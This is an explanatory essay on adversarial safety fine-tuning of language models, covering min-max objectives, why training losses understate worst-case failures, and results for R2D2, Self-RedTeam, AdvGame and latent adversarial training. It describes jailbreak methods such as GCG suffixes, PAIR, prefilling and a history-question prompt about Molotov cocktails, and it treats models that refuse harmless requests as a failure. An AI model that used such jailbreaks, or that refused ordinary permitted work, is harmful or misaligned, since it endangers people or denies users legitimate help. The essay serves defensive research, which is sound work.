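# Adversarial objectives in safety fine-tuning: how they fail silently and how to check

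## Adversarial objectives and why their failures can go unseen

Safety fine-tuning trains an already capable language model to refuse dangerous requests and to ignore instructions that strangers have hidden in the web pages or emails it reads. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer writes complete examples of good behaviour and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies malicious prompts, the model produces its own responses, and training reinforces the safe ones.

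Both methods depend on a limited stock of attacks, which come from human red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave to find its faults), other language models and real misuse. A model can quickly learn the particular patterns in these attacks, as Wallace and colleagues point out, and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Adversarial training tries to avoid this by searching for inputs or perturbations that make the model fail and training the model on them. It can repeat the search as the model changes.

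### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises an average loss, where the loss is a number that is high when the model does the wrong thing. A low average is compatible with terrible behaviour on any single input, which is a poor bargain where one catastrophic failure is too many. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, start from this observation and replace each example's loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause on that example. In a form general enough for language models, the goal becomes

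$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{a\in A}\; \ell(\theta;\,x,y,a)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input from the training distribution D, and y is the behaviour the developer wants on x. A is the set of attacks the developer allows, and ℓ is the model's loss on x under an attack a from that set. Reading from the inside out, we find the attack that causes the highest loss on each input, average those losses over all inputs, and choose the parameters that minimise the average. This is a min-max objective because training minimises the same loss that the adversary maximises.

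The choice of A matters a great deal. Researchers who work on image classifiers usually let the attacker change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, such as 8/255 of its range, which gives a set that a computer can search. Language models have no such natural limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always leave the attacker's text unbounded, since any text might draw out a harmful answer. A developer defining the objective for a language model must therefore choose between a narrow A, which protects against little, and a vast A, of which they can search only small parts.

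### Why the training loss is a lower bound

Computing the inner maximum at each training step is infeasible for a network of any useful size. Exact methods exist for small networks, but they take too much computation to run during training, as *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains. Developers instead run an inner attack, a procedure that searches for the model's failures inside the training loop and returns the worst one it finds.

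On images the standard inner attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues made the basis of adversarial training in 2017. The attack starts from the original image or from a random point near it. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then moves every pixel one small step in whichever direction raises the loss, and puts any pixel that has strayed outside the allowed range back at the edge of that range (the "projection"). In symbols, one step is

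$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(\theta;\,x_t,y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. After a set number of steps the procedure hands over the image it has reached, and the model trains on that image. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) is explicit about the status of the result: the loss at that image is a lower bound on the maximum.

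Let L(θ) be the true worst-case loss, averaged over inputs, and let L̂(θ, f) be the loss against a particular inner attack f. Any attack the search returns belongs to A, so it can do no more damage than the worst member of A, and therefore L̂(θ, f) ≤ L(θ). An ordinary test loss is also an estimate, but it is unbiased, and a larger test set brings it closer to the true value. The loss against an attack can err only by being too low. More test examples don't correct this, because the error comes from the search, and the same search runs on every example.

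Uesato and colleagues give the gap a name, the model's *obscurity* to the attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta,f)$$

Rearranging this gives the training loss as the true worst-case loss, L(θ), minus the obscurity. Training can therefore lower the logged loss either by removing failures or by making them harder for this particular attack to find, so the gap is more than a measurement error. The training logs don't include L(θ), so the two cases can't be distinguished from inside the training loop.

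For example, suppose only three attacks exist. On any harmful request, a polite rephrasing gets a harmful answer 2% of the time, a role-play story 5% of the time, and a request in cipher 80% of the time. Let the loss be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so that the expected loss under an attack equals its success rate per attempt. The true maximum is 80%, but the inner attack can produce only rephrasings and stories, so the logged maximum is 5%. Suppose further training lowers the success rate of rephrasings to 0.5% and stories to 1%, while the cipher, which no training example uses, rises to 85%. The logged maximum has dropped from 5% to 1%, but the worst case has become worse. The log would show the same drop if training had also fixed the cipher problem.

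### How large the gap can be

Small image classifiers are the best place to look for real cases, because an exact solver can sometimes find the true maximum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example with a handwritten "eight". PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exact solver, under the same limit on pixel changes, found an image that the network classified as a "two". The failure occupied one corner of the allowed region, and the gradients did not lead there. This PGD search was far heavier than is practical in most training loops. *Certified Training* (2022), which compared PGD with exact solutions on 100 test images, notes that estimates from attacks always err in the same direction and that stronger attacks generally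 err by less.

For larger networks the gap can't be computed exactly, and the only way to learn about it is to run a stronger attack. If a second attack does more damage than the first, the difference is a lower bound on the first attack's obscurity. Uesato and colleagues tested five published defences for image classifiers this way. Their main attack needs no gradients from the network, so it can work where gradients are missing or useless. It nudges the image in random directions and uses the changes in output to estimate which way to move. The figures below are the share of images that each defended classifier still got right.

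| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | under 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Randomised inputs | 36% | under 1% |
| Non-differentiable input transformations | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47% | under 47% |

The four defences that process the image before classifying it lost nearly all their measured robustness, while adversarial training, in the last row, lost little under this attack. So a lower bound need not be loose, and training against a strong inner attack can produce robustness that survives a different and stronger search. But until someone ran the second attack, the defence that scored 75% looked better than adversarial training, which scored 47%.

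Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value is a guarantee. It works on small networks with tightly bounded attacks. For language models, Rando and colleagues find no existing defence whose security can be formally quantified. Searching for attacks is also harder, because text comes in discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so PGD cannot take a small step from one prompt to the next, and there is no differentiable formula for whether an answer is harmful. Researchers have often optimised a stand-in instead, such as the probability that the response begins with a phrase of agreement. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people found worse failures by hand than any automated method did. OpenAI's trained attacker has since done far better than human contestants in at least one setting, but a better search still gives only a lower bound on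 the worst-case loss.

### Where the adversary can sit

The formula leaves open what an attack is. In current work on language models the adversary sits in one of five places:

- **Input text.** The adversary writes or optimises the words that the model reads, whether in the user's message or in a document that the model opens.
- **Embeddings or activations.** The adversary adds a small vector to the numbers inside the network, either to the embeddings that represent each token or to the activations that later layers compute from them.
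- **A learned attacker model.** A second language model earns reward for writing attacks that work, and keeps learning as it goes.
- **A classifier reading representations.** A small classifier tries to detect some unwanted trait or piece of knowledge from the model's activations, and the model trains to leave it nothing to detect.
- **Simulated fine-tuning.** The training loop plays the part of someone who has the model's weights and retrains them to strip out the safeguards, and it adjusts the original model so that this retraining fails.

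Where the adversary acts affects both what it can reach and how well it can search. An attack on activations can use gradients, so PGD works again. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) gives the objectives for input attacks and activation attacks side by side, and they differ only in where the perturbation enters. But the search over activations also covers states that no input text could produce. Simulated fine-tuning gives the attacker the most freedom, since it can alter the model as well as the prompt. The inner problem then becomes a whole training run, which the loop can only approximate on a small scale.

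Adversarial objectives are now used outside the laboratory. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described automated red-teaming, trained with reinforcement learning, for a browser agent already in public use. In July 2026 the company announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models through prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following instructions it should not trust. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a production model, and had used weaker predecessors on earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production GPT-5 model. Together, the attacker's training and GPT-5.6's training form a min-max objective in two stages. GPT-Red first trained against a population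 of other models, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) states that the attacker generated the attacks for GPT-5.6 after its own training was complete.

The results also show that the success rate depends heavily on the type of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat itself. When the attack came through tools and outside content, the average was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Both figures are success rates per attempt, and an attacker who can try again has a better chance. If attempts were independent, 20 of them at 3.77% each would produce at least one success about 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but because retries can help the attacker, a report should specify whether it counts attempts or test cases.

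### Three kinds of silent failure

A silent failure is one that does not appear in the metrics logged during training or in the developer's usual tests. Adversarial objectives produce three kinds of silent failure, and each needs a different check.

Adversarial training can fail when the adversary becomes too weak to find the model's remaining failures. Gradient masking does this to a gradient-based attack, because the model's gradients no longer lead to failures that still exist. In the extreme case, catastrophic overfitting, robustness to strong attacks suddenly vanishes while robustness to the weak training attack stays high or rises. A learned attacker can also weaken through mode collapse, in which it narrows to a few tricks. Wallace and colleagues often saw this in early runs with a single defender. In all these cases the logged attack success rate falls, as it would if training were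 working. A stronger version of the same attack, with more steps, fresh starting points or a newly trained attacker, will usually reveal the remaining failures.

In other runs the adversary stays strong and the model overfits to it. The model resists the attack it trained on, even with more steps, but a different kind of attack will break it. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier for one epoch (a single pass through the training images) with adversarial training on small pixel changes, then tested it with 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Some checkpoints had improved, but most checkpoints from most of the runs were less robust to the new attacks than the classifier had been before adversarial training. Testing fresh images with the old attack would not have revealed this. Detecting it requires an attack from another family that the developer has kept out of training.

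The measurement can also be misleading, regardless of what the model and the adversary are doing. Success is easy to define for attacks on image classifiers, because the attack works if the classifier gives the wrong label. With language models, somebody has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful, and developers mostly leave that to another model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. An attack that works on the model may also fool the judge, and so be recorded as a failure. And if a developer builds the judge into the defence, so that the system blocks whatever the judge would flag, the system gets a perfect score by construction.

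A bad judge also makes the other two kinds of failure harder to diagnose. If the judge misses a certain style of attack, the adversary appears in the log to have stopped succeeding, and the developer may spend weeks strengthening a search that was already working. If the judge's verdict also sets the reward, a learned attacker gets no reward for that style and gradually stops using it, so the judge's error makes the contest actually collapse.

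If the loss counts only harmful answers, a model that refuses every request is an exact solution to the min-max problem, even with a perfect judge and a perfect search. Against that model, the three invented attacks (rephrasings, stories and ciphers) would all succeed 0% of the time. The logged loss and the true worst-case loss would both be zero, but the model would be useless.

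## Setting the rewards so that refusing everything does not win

Refusing every request minimises a loss that counts only harmful answers. The natural remedy is to reward useful answers more than refusals, but this can still fail in an adversarial game, because the attacker picks the requests and gains nothing by sending ones that the model can answer well.

### Two equilibria with the same score

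*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The paper's theory uses a simple version of the game, in which the attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender receives the score and the attacker receives its negative, so the game is zero-sum.

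Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. A refusal always scores 0, so a defender at equilibrium must average at least 0. If some prompt drew a reply that scored below 0, the attacker would do better by sending that prompt every time, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

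The theorem does not guarantee that the defender is useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rewards for the same game: −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 or more for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a refusal, whatever the prompt. It describes two very different equilibria.

In one equilibrium, the defender refuses everything. It scores 0 against every attacker, so the attacker cannot improve its own score by changing its prompts. The defender cannot improve its score either if the attacker sends only prompts on which answering earns nothing on average.

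In the other, the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt. An attacker who sends this defender a harmless request loses, because the defender earns a positive reward for a helpful answer. The attacker therefore sends malicious prompts instead, for which the best safe reply earns 0.

Both games end with malicious prompts, safe replies and an average reward of 0. Every equilibrium has this average reward when malicious prompts of this kind exist, because the defender can guarantee at least 0 by refusing and the attacker can keep the reward from rising above 0 by sending only those prompts. The useless defender and the ideal one differ only on harmless requests, which the attacker has stopped sending, so neither the reward curve nor the attack success rate can distinguish them.

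The proof for the refusing defender needs a particular kind of attacker. La Malfa and colleagues start from a reference attacker that concentrates on prompts where answering brings no positive reward, and they keep the real attacker close to it. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that two attackers give to each prompt. For any defender, they show that

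$$|V(\pi_A,\pi_D)-V(\pi_A',\pi_D)| \le 2\,D_{TV}(\pi_A,\pi_A')$$

where V is the defender's expected reward, π_D is the defender's strategy, and π_A and π_A′ are two attackers. At a distance of 0.05, for instance, the defender's best achievable reward can rise by at most 0.1. But even a small positive reward would tempt the defender to start answering, so closeness alone isn't enough. La Malfa and colleagues also require that the attacker leave no defender strategy with a positive expected reward.

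The result therefore shows only that training can end in universal refusal. It does not apply if the attacker keeps sending enough harmless requests that the defender can answer safely.

### When refusal is the best response

Suppose a useful, safe reply earns 1 and an unsafe reply earns −1. If the defender tries to answer and produces a useful, safe reply with probability q, and an unsafe one otherwise, its expected reward is

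$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q-1$$

A refusal earns 0, so refusing is the best response whenever q, the probability that an answer is safe, is below one half. At q = 0.4, answering has an expected reward of −0.2. At q = 0.6 the expected reward is 0.2, so the defender should answer even though 40% of its replies will be unsafe.

Few developers would accept that last figure, and the obvious correction is to penalize harm more heavily. If a useful reply earns a reward of b and an unsafe one incurs a penalty of c, the defender does better by answering only when q exceeds c/(b + c). When the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 0.9, so the defender refuses even requests that it could have answered safely 85% of the time. No choice of b and c removes the problem, because raising the threshold makes the defender refuse more requests it could have answered safely, while lowering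 it lets through more unsafe replies.

q depends only partly on skill. If the attacker disguises harmful requests so well that the defender can't tell them from harmless ones, q can't exceed the share of harmless requests in the mixture. Better attacks therefore strengthen the incentive to refuse anything that resembles an attack. Refusal can also sustain itself in reinforcement learning, because a model that almost never answers rarely produces the useful replies that would earn a reward.

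### How R2D2's refusals escaped notice

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has appeared in R2D2, a well-known defence introduced in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). R2D2 trains a model while an automated search keeps optimising prompts against it. One term in the loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer, another raises the probability of a fixed refusal sentence, and a third trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

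In the published results, the attack used in training succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Mazeika and colleagues took the MT-Bench result as a sign that the method could preserve general performance.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), found that researchers tested such models differently for safety and for usefulness. Safety tests used the chat template, the fixed markers and layout that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Common tests of usefulness, such as the knowledge tests MMLU and ARC, left it out, even though real users can't switch it off when they want a helpful answer.

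Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the 60.3% scored by Zephyr, a similar model that had no adversarial training. ARC could not have revealed a refusal, because its scoring compares the probabilities of the listed answers and the model never writes a reply.

Xhonneux and colleagues then used the template for harmless requests. They wrote 40 in the same grammatical style as the harmful requests in HarmBench, including "Tell me a story" and a request for instructions on building a bike. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them, while Zephyr answered all 40. On 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr refused none. A version of Zephyr that they had trained themselves, with attacks on its embeddings, refused 217, so the problem was not unique to R2D2.

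The template is only part of the explanation, because MT-Bench uses it and still did not reveal the problem. The other cause was the wording of the requests. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it showed the same pattern with a request for bomb-making instructions. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. It had also learned something about harm. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased the harmful test requests politely, R2D2 gave harmful answers in 12.5% of cases, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr.

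The choice of comparison model also made the loss of usefulness look small. Xhonneux and colleagues measured an MT-Bench score of 5.74, down from 7.28 for Zephyr, which Mazeika and colleagues themselves called the natural comparison.

### Harmless data and penalties for drift

R2D2 already included the most common remedy, a loss on harmless data. Such data helps only if the model can't tell it apart from the harmful data by some superficial feature. If nearly all the blunt commands in training are harmful, refusing blunt commands lowers the safety loss and barely raises the loss on harmless data.

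The term that suppresses harmful answers uses the logarithm of their probability, which has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the model has become safe. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this term dominate in early experiments, and those models generally stopped answering harmless requests. To prevent this, they used seven harmless examples for every harmful one and almost switched off each safety term once it passed a cut-off.

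Liu and colleagues measured what harmless data adds to Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-14B. After self-play alone, the model complied with 95.5% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). But its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the quality of its answers with those of another model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Measuring compliance alone would have given little hint of this drop. Adding the harmless data, as supervised training on the original model's own answers, raised the win rate to 38.1% and compliance to 96.9%. It also made the model less safe, raising the success rate of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts from 27.2% to 37.2%.

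A second remedy penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the usual form, with a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where π_ref is the original model and r is the reward for reply y to prompt x. The original model's habits still count, but a reward can overwhelm them. Take β = 0.1 and suppose that refusing a certain prompt earns 1 more than answering it. The exponential then multiplies the odds of refusal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Refusal becomes the more likely reply even if the original model refused that prompt only once in 20,000 tries. A drift penalty slows the move towards refusal, but it can't correct a reward that favours refusing.

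Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a method that uses the original model as an anchor instead of harmless data. On Phi-3-mini, it answered 90% of the 40 harmless requests, while their method with harmless data answered 65%. On Mistral 7B the order reversed, with the anchored method answering about 64% and the one with harmless data answering 100%. Results from two small models are not enough to establish which remedy is better, but they show that neither is reliable enough to use without testing.

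### Rewarding the answer itself

Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam on a different game from the one in their theorem, and the difference bears on La Malfa and colleagues' objection. In training, half of the seed prompts are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious while keeping them harmless, and it is rewarded when the defender refuses one. The defender earns one reward for a safe reply and another for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer.

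If both rewards are set to 1, with −1 for failure, refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one earns 2. Refusing a harmless request earns 0, and complying with a harmful one earns −2. On an even mixture of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything averages 1, while one that can tell the requests apart averages 2, so refusing everything is no longer the best strategy for a capable defender.

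Refusing everything can still be the best strategy for a defender that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the defender estimates that a prompt is harmless with probability p, refusing earns 2(1 − p) on average and answering earns 4p − 2, so answering is better only when p is above two thirds. If half the prompts are harmless and the defender can't tell which, it should refuse them all.

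After training, the models refused more harmless requests but were far from refusing everything. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.4% before training. A variant without private reasoning before each reply complied with only 52.8%. La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that compliance on another test of harmless requests fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

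An agent that reads web pages could likewise avoid every hidden instruction by refusing to open any page, so its reward has to depend on finishing the user's task as well as on ignoring the attacker.

### Games that are not zero-sum

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum reward gives the attacker the wrong goal. The attacker wins if it can make the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The attacker can then succeed without finding any request that the defender misjudges.

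AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models. The defender earns a reward for deflecting harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish does not help the attacker in either case. A judge compares pairs of replies and decides which is better, and a separate check disqualifies attacks that change the intent of the original request.

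Deflecting means engaging with the request and offering safe, related information instead of just refusing. The judge's instructions assign a flat refusal 3 to 5 points out of 10 and a constructive redirection 8 to 10. La Malfa and colleagues' argument requires refusal to be the best available reply to a malicious prompt, which is no longer true under this scoring. The defender therefore has a reason to do better than refuse, even if the attacker sends only malicious prompts.

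The method worked well on Qwen2.5-7B. The success rate of HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks fell from 31.6% to 4.7%, while compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell only from 100% to 94.4%. The results on Llama were less favourable. The table gives Paulus and colleagues' figures for several defences. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. The last three rows use Llama 3 8B and the others use Llama 3.1 8B.

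| Model or defence | HarmBench jailbreaks that succeed | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| AdvGame, judge compares pairs | 7.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| AdvGame, judge gives scores | 1.7% | 45.6% | 80.8% |
| Lifelong safety alignment | 1.3% | 11.2% | 59.2% |
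| Circuit breakers | 7.3% | 48.4% | 82.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 7.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |

A developer who chose by attack success rate alone would pick lifelong safety alignment, which trains an attacker and a defender in alternation, but it answers only about one in nine of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Over-refusal is harder to spot in the main version of AdvGame, which improved on XSTest and on Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality, but refused about three in ten harmless prompts structured like jailbreaks.

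Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to produce enough difficult harmless prompts. They point out that Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap between Llama and Qwen. But the attacker and defender changed together in these comparisons, so the Llama defender could equally be the cause. Training the Llama defender against the Qwen attacker would help separate the two explanations.

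It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dropping the zero-sum rule, because Paulus and colleagues report no experiment that changes only that rule. The version of AdvGame whose judge gives scores is also not zero-sum, but on Llama it refused more harmless prompts than the zero-sum Self-RedTeam did. In the Qwen experiments, replacing pairwise comparisons with scores raised the HarmBench attack success rate from 4.7% to 14.1%, and generating training replies with the latest model, instead of a running average of recent ones, raised it to 19.9%.

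### Measuring over-refusal

Developers can check for over-refusal by sending the finished model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in the format it will receive in deployment, and counting how many it answers. The system prompt, chat template and sampling settings should match those of the safety tests, so that both results are measured under the same conditions.

The harmless requests need to resemble the training attacks in several ways. XSTest covers alarming words and WildJailbreak covers suspicious structure. The Llama results show that a model can improve on one while getting much worse on the other. R2D2's failure shows that grammar also needs a test. Writing each request both as a command and as a polite question would expose that failure directly.

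Developers should also run the same test on the original model, because published figures are hard to compare. For Qwen2.5-7B before any adversarial training, Liu and colleagues report 94.8% compliance on XSTest, La Malfa and colleagues 91.2%, and Paulus and colleagues 82.4%. A defended model that scored 88% would look worse than the original against either of the first two baselines and better against the third.

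A result for one training run also does not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues found that latent adversarial training cut XSTest compliance on Llama 3.1 8B from 92.4% to 0.4%. The released Llama 3 8B model that Paulus and colleagues tested still answered 62% of the prompts.

A small test can reveal a severe problem but can't rule out a moderate one. With 40 requests, R2D2's 42.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 58%, which is plainly bad. But a model that answers all 40 could still be refusing up to about 7% of such requests. Bringing that limit below 1% would take around 300 requests without a refusal.

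## Choosing whether to attack words, embeddings or hidden activations

After setting the rewards, a developer has to decide whether the inner attack may change the prompt's tokens, their embeddings, or the activations in later layers. Most real attackers can send only text, so attacking tokens matches the threat most closely. But token attacks are slow, while gradient methods such as PGD can search embeddings and activations quickly. Training against attacks on embeddings or activations helps only if a model that withstands small changes to them also withstands hostile text, and the evidence for that is mixed.

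### R2D2 searches for a suffix

R2D2, the defence whose model learned to refuse blunt commands, trains against a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of tokens (the suffix) to the end of a harmful request and edits it until the model is likely to begin a harmful answer. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on several hundred edited suffixes and keeps the best one. It needs these runs because the gradient predicts only the effect of small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. R2D2 then trains the model to refuse the request with the suffix attached.

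A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a full GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2 reduces this work by running shorter searches and updating the attack only once every few training steps, but one adversarial example still takes 2,565 forward passes, which produce the model's output, and 5 backward passes, which produce gradients. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a single weight update took about 26 minutes on one A100 GPU.

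### Continuous adversarial training shifts the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the suffix search with a search over embeddings. For a harmful request x, the attack adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token and improves all of these vectors together:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid E(x)+\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

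Here E(x) is the list of embeddings, α is the step size, and ỹ is a harmful answer the developer chose in advance. The attack is "targeted", meaning it raises the probability of this answer rather than only making a refusal less likely. After ten steps, the model trains to refuse despite the shift, with much the same loss as R2D2. A weight update took about 3 seconds, although its batches were a quarter the size of R2D2's.

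The limit ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding, depending on the model. Two embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a ball with a radius of 0.1 times that length will rarely contain another token's embedding. Nearly all the points the attack tries are therefore ones that no text can reach. This means the attack isn't a faster way of trying the same suffixes, and any protection against text attacks has to come from the model generalising.

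### Targeted latent adversarial training shifts the activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack further into the network. Call the part of the model below the attacked layer f and the part above it g. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attack looks for the shift that makes the harmful answer most likely:

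$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Training then makes the refusal likely in spite of that shift:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big)$$

The loss 𝓛 is low when the model is likely to give the answer named after the comma. The attacker and the model minimise the same kind of loss for different answers, so this objective is closely related to the min-max objective but isn't an exact case of it. In the experiments on harmful requests, both sides also used a term that lowers the other answer's probability.

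The attack shifts activations only at the tokens of the request, because the attacker and the model work with different answers and a shift at the tokens of one answer would have no matching tokens in the other. Casper and colleagues earlier used an untargeted version, which only pushes the model away from the good answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

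The norm bound ε limits how far the attacker can move the activations, measured as straight-line distance (the L2 norm). If ε is too small, the attack fails and the method reduces to plain refusal training. If it is too large, the attacker can overwrite whatever the activations represented, and the model has to learn to refuse from states that no request would produce. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying several values. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the equivalent limit on embeddings, along with the strength of the penalty for drift, and obtained versions of Gemma 2B ranging from highly robust but useless to slightly more capable but less robust than the original.

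Attacking several layers at once usually worked better than attacking one, and Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four, spaced roughly evenly. In the experiments on harmful requests these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The attack optimises the four shifts together, with a separate limit on the size of each. The choice of layers is a rule of thumb from trial and error, and they report that results depended heavily on the layers, the size of the shift and the dataset.

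As with R2D2, the training needs a benign-data term to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. For Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated the adversarial training with ordinary training on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. For Llama 3, they penalised the model when its predictions on the same conversations differed from the original model's, which generally worked better. The benign-data term also made training more stable.

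### What the 2024 experiments found

The model that Sheshadri and colleagues tested against jailbreaks was trained with attacks on both embeddings and activations. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. "Refusal training" uses the same pairs of good and bad answers but doesn't attack embeddings or activations. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Prefilling starts the model's reply with the first words of a harmful answer.

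| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot jailbreak with GCG succeeds | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Much of the improvement against GCG and prefilling came from refusal training alone, which is easy to miss when comparing only the first and last columns. Refusal training alone appeared to make the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and only the version with inner attacks improved on the original. General ability fell by about 2.5 points on MMLU. The true attack success rates may be lower than those shown, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated by hand that in some cases most of the successes recorded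 by the automatic judge were false positives.

The results for Llama 3 don't show how much the attack on activations contributed, because there was no version with embedding attacks alone. Llama 2 did have such a version, and combining the two attacks made the model more robust on average than embedding attacks alone. The combined method also matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

The combined method required about 9 times as many forward and backward passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 required 6,558 times as many. The gap in GPU hours was much smaller, but R2D2 still used about 36 times as many as the combined method, enough to determine whether a small laboratory could run the method at all.

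Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break the Llama 3 model by hand. They found this relatively difficult, but one prompt that worked was presented as a school question about the history of Molotov cocktails and ended by asking how to make one. It needed no optimisation, and any attacker could have written it.

### Evidence that the protection carries over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether models that resist embedding attacks also resist suffix attacks. Across versions of Gemma 2B trained with different limits, loss under an embedding attack correlated with loss under GCG at 0.99 (p = 0.0075). Those figures imply only four data points, all from the same small model and the same training method at different strengths, so we can't infer much about how well an embedding attack predicts robustness in a differently trained model. In a separate experiment, which is more persuasive,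 fine-tuning Gemma in the same way without any inner attack did not make it more robust.

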